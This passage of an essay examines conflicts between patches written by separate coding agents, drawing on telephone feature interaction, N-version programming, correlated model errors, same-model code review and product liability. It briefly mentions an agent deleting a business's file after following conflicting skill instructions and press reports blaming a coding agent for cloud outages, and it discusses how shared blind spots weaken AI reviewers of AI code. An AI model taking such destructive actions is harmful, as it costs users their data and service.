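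Speed also makes it more practical to reject the later of two conflicting changes and start again. A coding agent can quickly redo its patch on top of the current code, so this is often reasonable. A telephone company that found a conflict late could have lost months of work by doing the same.

### Deciding which behaviour is wanted

Zave gives an example in which engineers can't tell from the software which behavior is correct. A subscriber is using call waiting to talk to two people in turn and wants to move to another phone. The system could move both conversations or only the active one. Engineers can build either version, but first someone has to decide which one subscribers should get.

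Patches and skills raise the same kind of question as telephone features, and faster coding doesn't answer it. Agents do have one advantage, because their work usually starts from a written request. A telephone exchange had no record of why Alice forwarded her calls to Bob, but a coding agent can read what another agent's user asked for. In ParallACT, reading these requests helped considerably when the agents could also exchange messages.

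Sharing the requests does not settle which one should take priority if they are incompatible. It may also be impractical on a large project. Mediratta and colleagues argue that collecting requests from thousands of developers in one place would cause delays and create a single point of failure. In a toolchain, the agent can ask its user, who is often the only person with a reason to care about that combination of skills.

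### One model as many authors

Telephone features often came from different teams, which might share few habits. Coding agents can be much more alike, because simultaneous pull requests in a project usually come from the same agent product. If the same model wrote many of the patches, they may share both useful conventions and mistakes.

Even human programmers working separately make the same mistakes more often than one might expect. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested a method for making software more reliable. Several people write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and takes the majority answer. The method works best if the versions fail on different inputs.

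Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program to decide, from radar data, whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every program on a million random tests. Even the worst program gave correct results on 99% of the tests. Two or more programs failed on the same test 1,255 times, whereas their individual failure rates imply that this would have happened about 126 times if the failures had been independent.

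The shared faults occurred in programs from both universities, so where the students studied doesn't explain them. Some parts of the problem were easy to get wrong. For example, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot one of the two possible arrangements. Some supporters of the method criticised the experiment. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* says that some critics misdescribed the work, which tested only whether failures were independent.

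*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the programs the agents wrote passed the entry test. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the faulty programs contained the same geometrical mistake. They had to find the smallest circle containing three points, but calculated the circle through all three, which can be larger.

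Using different agent products only modestly reduced how often programs failed the same tests. When both programs in a pair had failures, they failed exactly the same tests in 65% of pairs from the same product and 55% of pairs from different products.

Voting still helped. On average, a single program failed 387 of the million tests, while a group of three failed 131. Much of this gain came from the 27 of the 48 programs that never failed. Of the groups with a perfect record, 87% contained at least two of these programs, so the third could not affect the result.

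Using different models brings some benefit. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, collected programs from twelve models for 224 problems. To measure overlap, they compared the number of tests that two programs both failed with the number expected by chance:

E = F₁ × F₂ / T

If two programs failed independently, they would share F₁F₂/T failures on average, where F₁ and F₂ are the numbers of tests that each program fails and T is the total number of tests. Two programs that each fail 10 tests out of 100 would therefore share one failure on average. The observed overlap was far larger. Voting among five programs achieved only 44% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, and less than 30% when one model had written all five.

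Better models may not be more independent. Both *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) and *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models tended to make more similar mistakes. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) summarizes a result from the first paper: when two models both got a question wrong on one set of tests, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. On a question with four choices, random wrong answers would match a third of the time.

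All this evidence comes from models doing the same job, whereas two patches usually do different jobs. Patches can also conflict when neither contains a mistake, as in the payroll example. The similarity of models' errors therefore doesn't directly measure how often patches will conflict.

### Shared conventions

If one model writes both patches, it may choose matching names and data formats without discussion, but the evidence for this is weak. Subramanian and colleagues found that same-agent and mixed pairs did not clearly differ in textual conflicts. In ParallACT, two separate sessions of the same model did much worse than a single agent on complementary tasks, so shared habits are not enough to ensure that separate changes work together.

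Shared habits can also cause conflicts. Zave describes a feature called Call ASAP, which waits until two people's phones are free and then connects them. Suppose Alice and Bob both use it to reach each other while Alice is on another call:

1. Alice hangs up, and both phones become free.
2. Both copies of the feature try to set up a call at about the same time.
3. Each copy makes a phone busy, so neither can reach both people.
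4. Both copies wait for the same short time and try again, with the same result.

The feature works when only one person uses it, but two copies keep failing because they follow the same timetable. Coding agents can have similar trouble if they independently choose the same name for different things, like the two sub-agents that put their test files in a folder with the same name.

### Shared blind spots in tests and reviews

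Similar errors are a bigger concern when one model checks another's work. Suppose 10% of patches contain an error and a reviewer misses 20% of errors. If the reviewer's misses are unrelated to the kinds of error the author makes, 2% of patches will pass review with an error. If the reviewer shares the author's blind spots and misses 60% of the author's errors, 6% will.

*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, 2026) found that when a language model writes tests for existing faulty code, the tests often treat the fault as correct behaviour. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) reports that this effect cut the share of faults detected from 25% to about 14% on small programming problems. It also notes that a mistaken test can pass and cover the changed code, so a project that judges tests by those two measures will count it as good.

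Starting a new session may remove part of the problem. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often failed to correct errors in their own output but could correct the same errors when they came from outside. The models tested were less capable than current ones, but the result suggests that some of the difficulty comes from the conversation in which a model did the work.

Song tested whether adding a different model as a reviewer helps further. The experiment used 30 pieces of code and writing, all produced by one model, with 150 planted errors. Two reviews by the same model in fresh sessions found 42.7% of the errors. Replacing one of them with a review by another company's model raised this to 56.7%. But two reviews by the strongest outside model were not significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one.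 Because the errors were planted, the experiment also couldn't test whether a model overlooks the mistakes it tends to make itself.

Data from real projects are not yet enough to answer this question. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) examined pull requests that one AI agent had written and another had reviewed. Public records usually list the product but not the underlying model, so the researchers could not tell whether the author and the reviewer used different models.

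AI reviewers can still find errors that people miss. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) reports a benchmark of 1,800 review tasks. The best agent's top five comments caught 79.6% of the bugs that people had found before merging and 64.2% of those that people had found only afterwards. The best model mostly read code, and ran it in fewer than a tenth of its steps.

However, each of those tasks asked for a review of a single pull request. In the price cache example, a reviewer who sees only the bulk update and the code it started from cannot know about the cache. Using a different model would not help, because the reviewer needs the other patch. A different model is more likely to help once the reviewer has both changes and only needs to notice that they conflict.

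### Who is responsible when only the combination fails?

Calder and colleagues asked who has to fix the problem when services from several companies fail only when they run together. Better detection would not answer this question. They considered the service companies, their vendors, the network operator and even the users, and expected social, commercial and possibly legal forces to determine the answer. The answer also affects the design, because an operator that is responsible might put checks in the shared interface, while service companies might have to build them into their own products.

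Responsibility is simpler when one company sells the whole combination. In an example from the review, a car has a security feature that keeps the doors locked and a safety feature that unlocks them after a collision, so a thief can get in by hitting the front of the parked car. The owner can complain to the manufacturer without knowing which feature was at fault. A website's customers can complain to the company that runs it in much the same way, even if dozens of agents wrote the code, but the company still has to decide who is responsible internally.

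A common approach is to assign responsibility for each contribution. Under *AI Coding Assistants* in the Linux kernel documentation, AI agents may not sign off a patch, and the person who submits it must review the code and take full responsibility for it. The patch should also carry a tag naming the AI tool and model version, which could later show whether the same model wrote two conflicting patches.

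This gives every patch a responsible person, but nobody is automatically responsible for how two patches work together. In the payroll example, one submitter could correctly confirm that the central filter protects the page, and the other that the export function does. Both would have met their obligations for the code they reviewed, but ordinary employees could still download everyone's salary after the merge.

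Requiring a more senior reviewer would not necessarily solve this, because a senior engineer who approves patches one at a time could miss the payroll conflict too. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that junior and mid-level engineers at Amazon now need a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes, and describes an internal briefing that linked a series of incidents to such changes. Amazon told Fortune (2026) that there was no such requirement, that only one of the incidents discussed was related to AI, and that none involved AI-written code. Tech Brew (2026) describes a separate dispute over outages at Amazon's cloud business, which press reports attributed to a coding agent and Amazon blamed on people.

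Merge queues assign the repair work differently. The queue rejects the later of two conflicting patches, so the author of that patch usually has to fix the problem. This is practical because the earlier patch is already in the code, but it doesn't mean the later author made the mistake.

Toolchains are harder because the supplier of each part may never have heard of the others. European product liability law partly addresses this. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, whether a product is defective depends partly on the reasonably foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. Manufacturers of defective components can be liable as well as manufacturers of the whole product. These rules cover software and AI systems (Pliauskaite 2024, *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*), and EU countries must put them into national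 law by 9 December 2026 (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*).

A smart-home app that closes a water valve when it detects a leak can also cut off the fire sprinklers. If a family suffered damage as a result, a court might have to decide whether the app's maker should have expected some homes to have sprinklers on the same valve. This test would be harder to meet if nobody could reasonably have foreseen the combination.

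The directive also deals with damage to consumers. A business might lose its customer accounts because an agent followed one skill's instruction to make a backup and another's to delete the file. The business would probably have to rely on its contracts with suppliers, and if it had installed free skills from two strangers, it might have no such contract.
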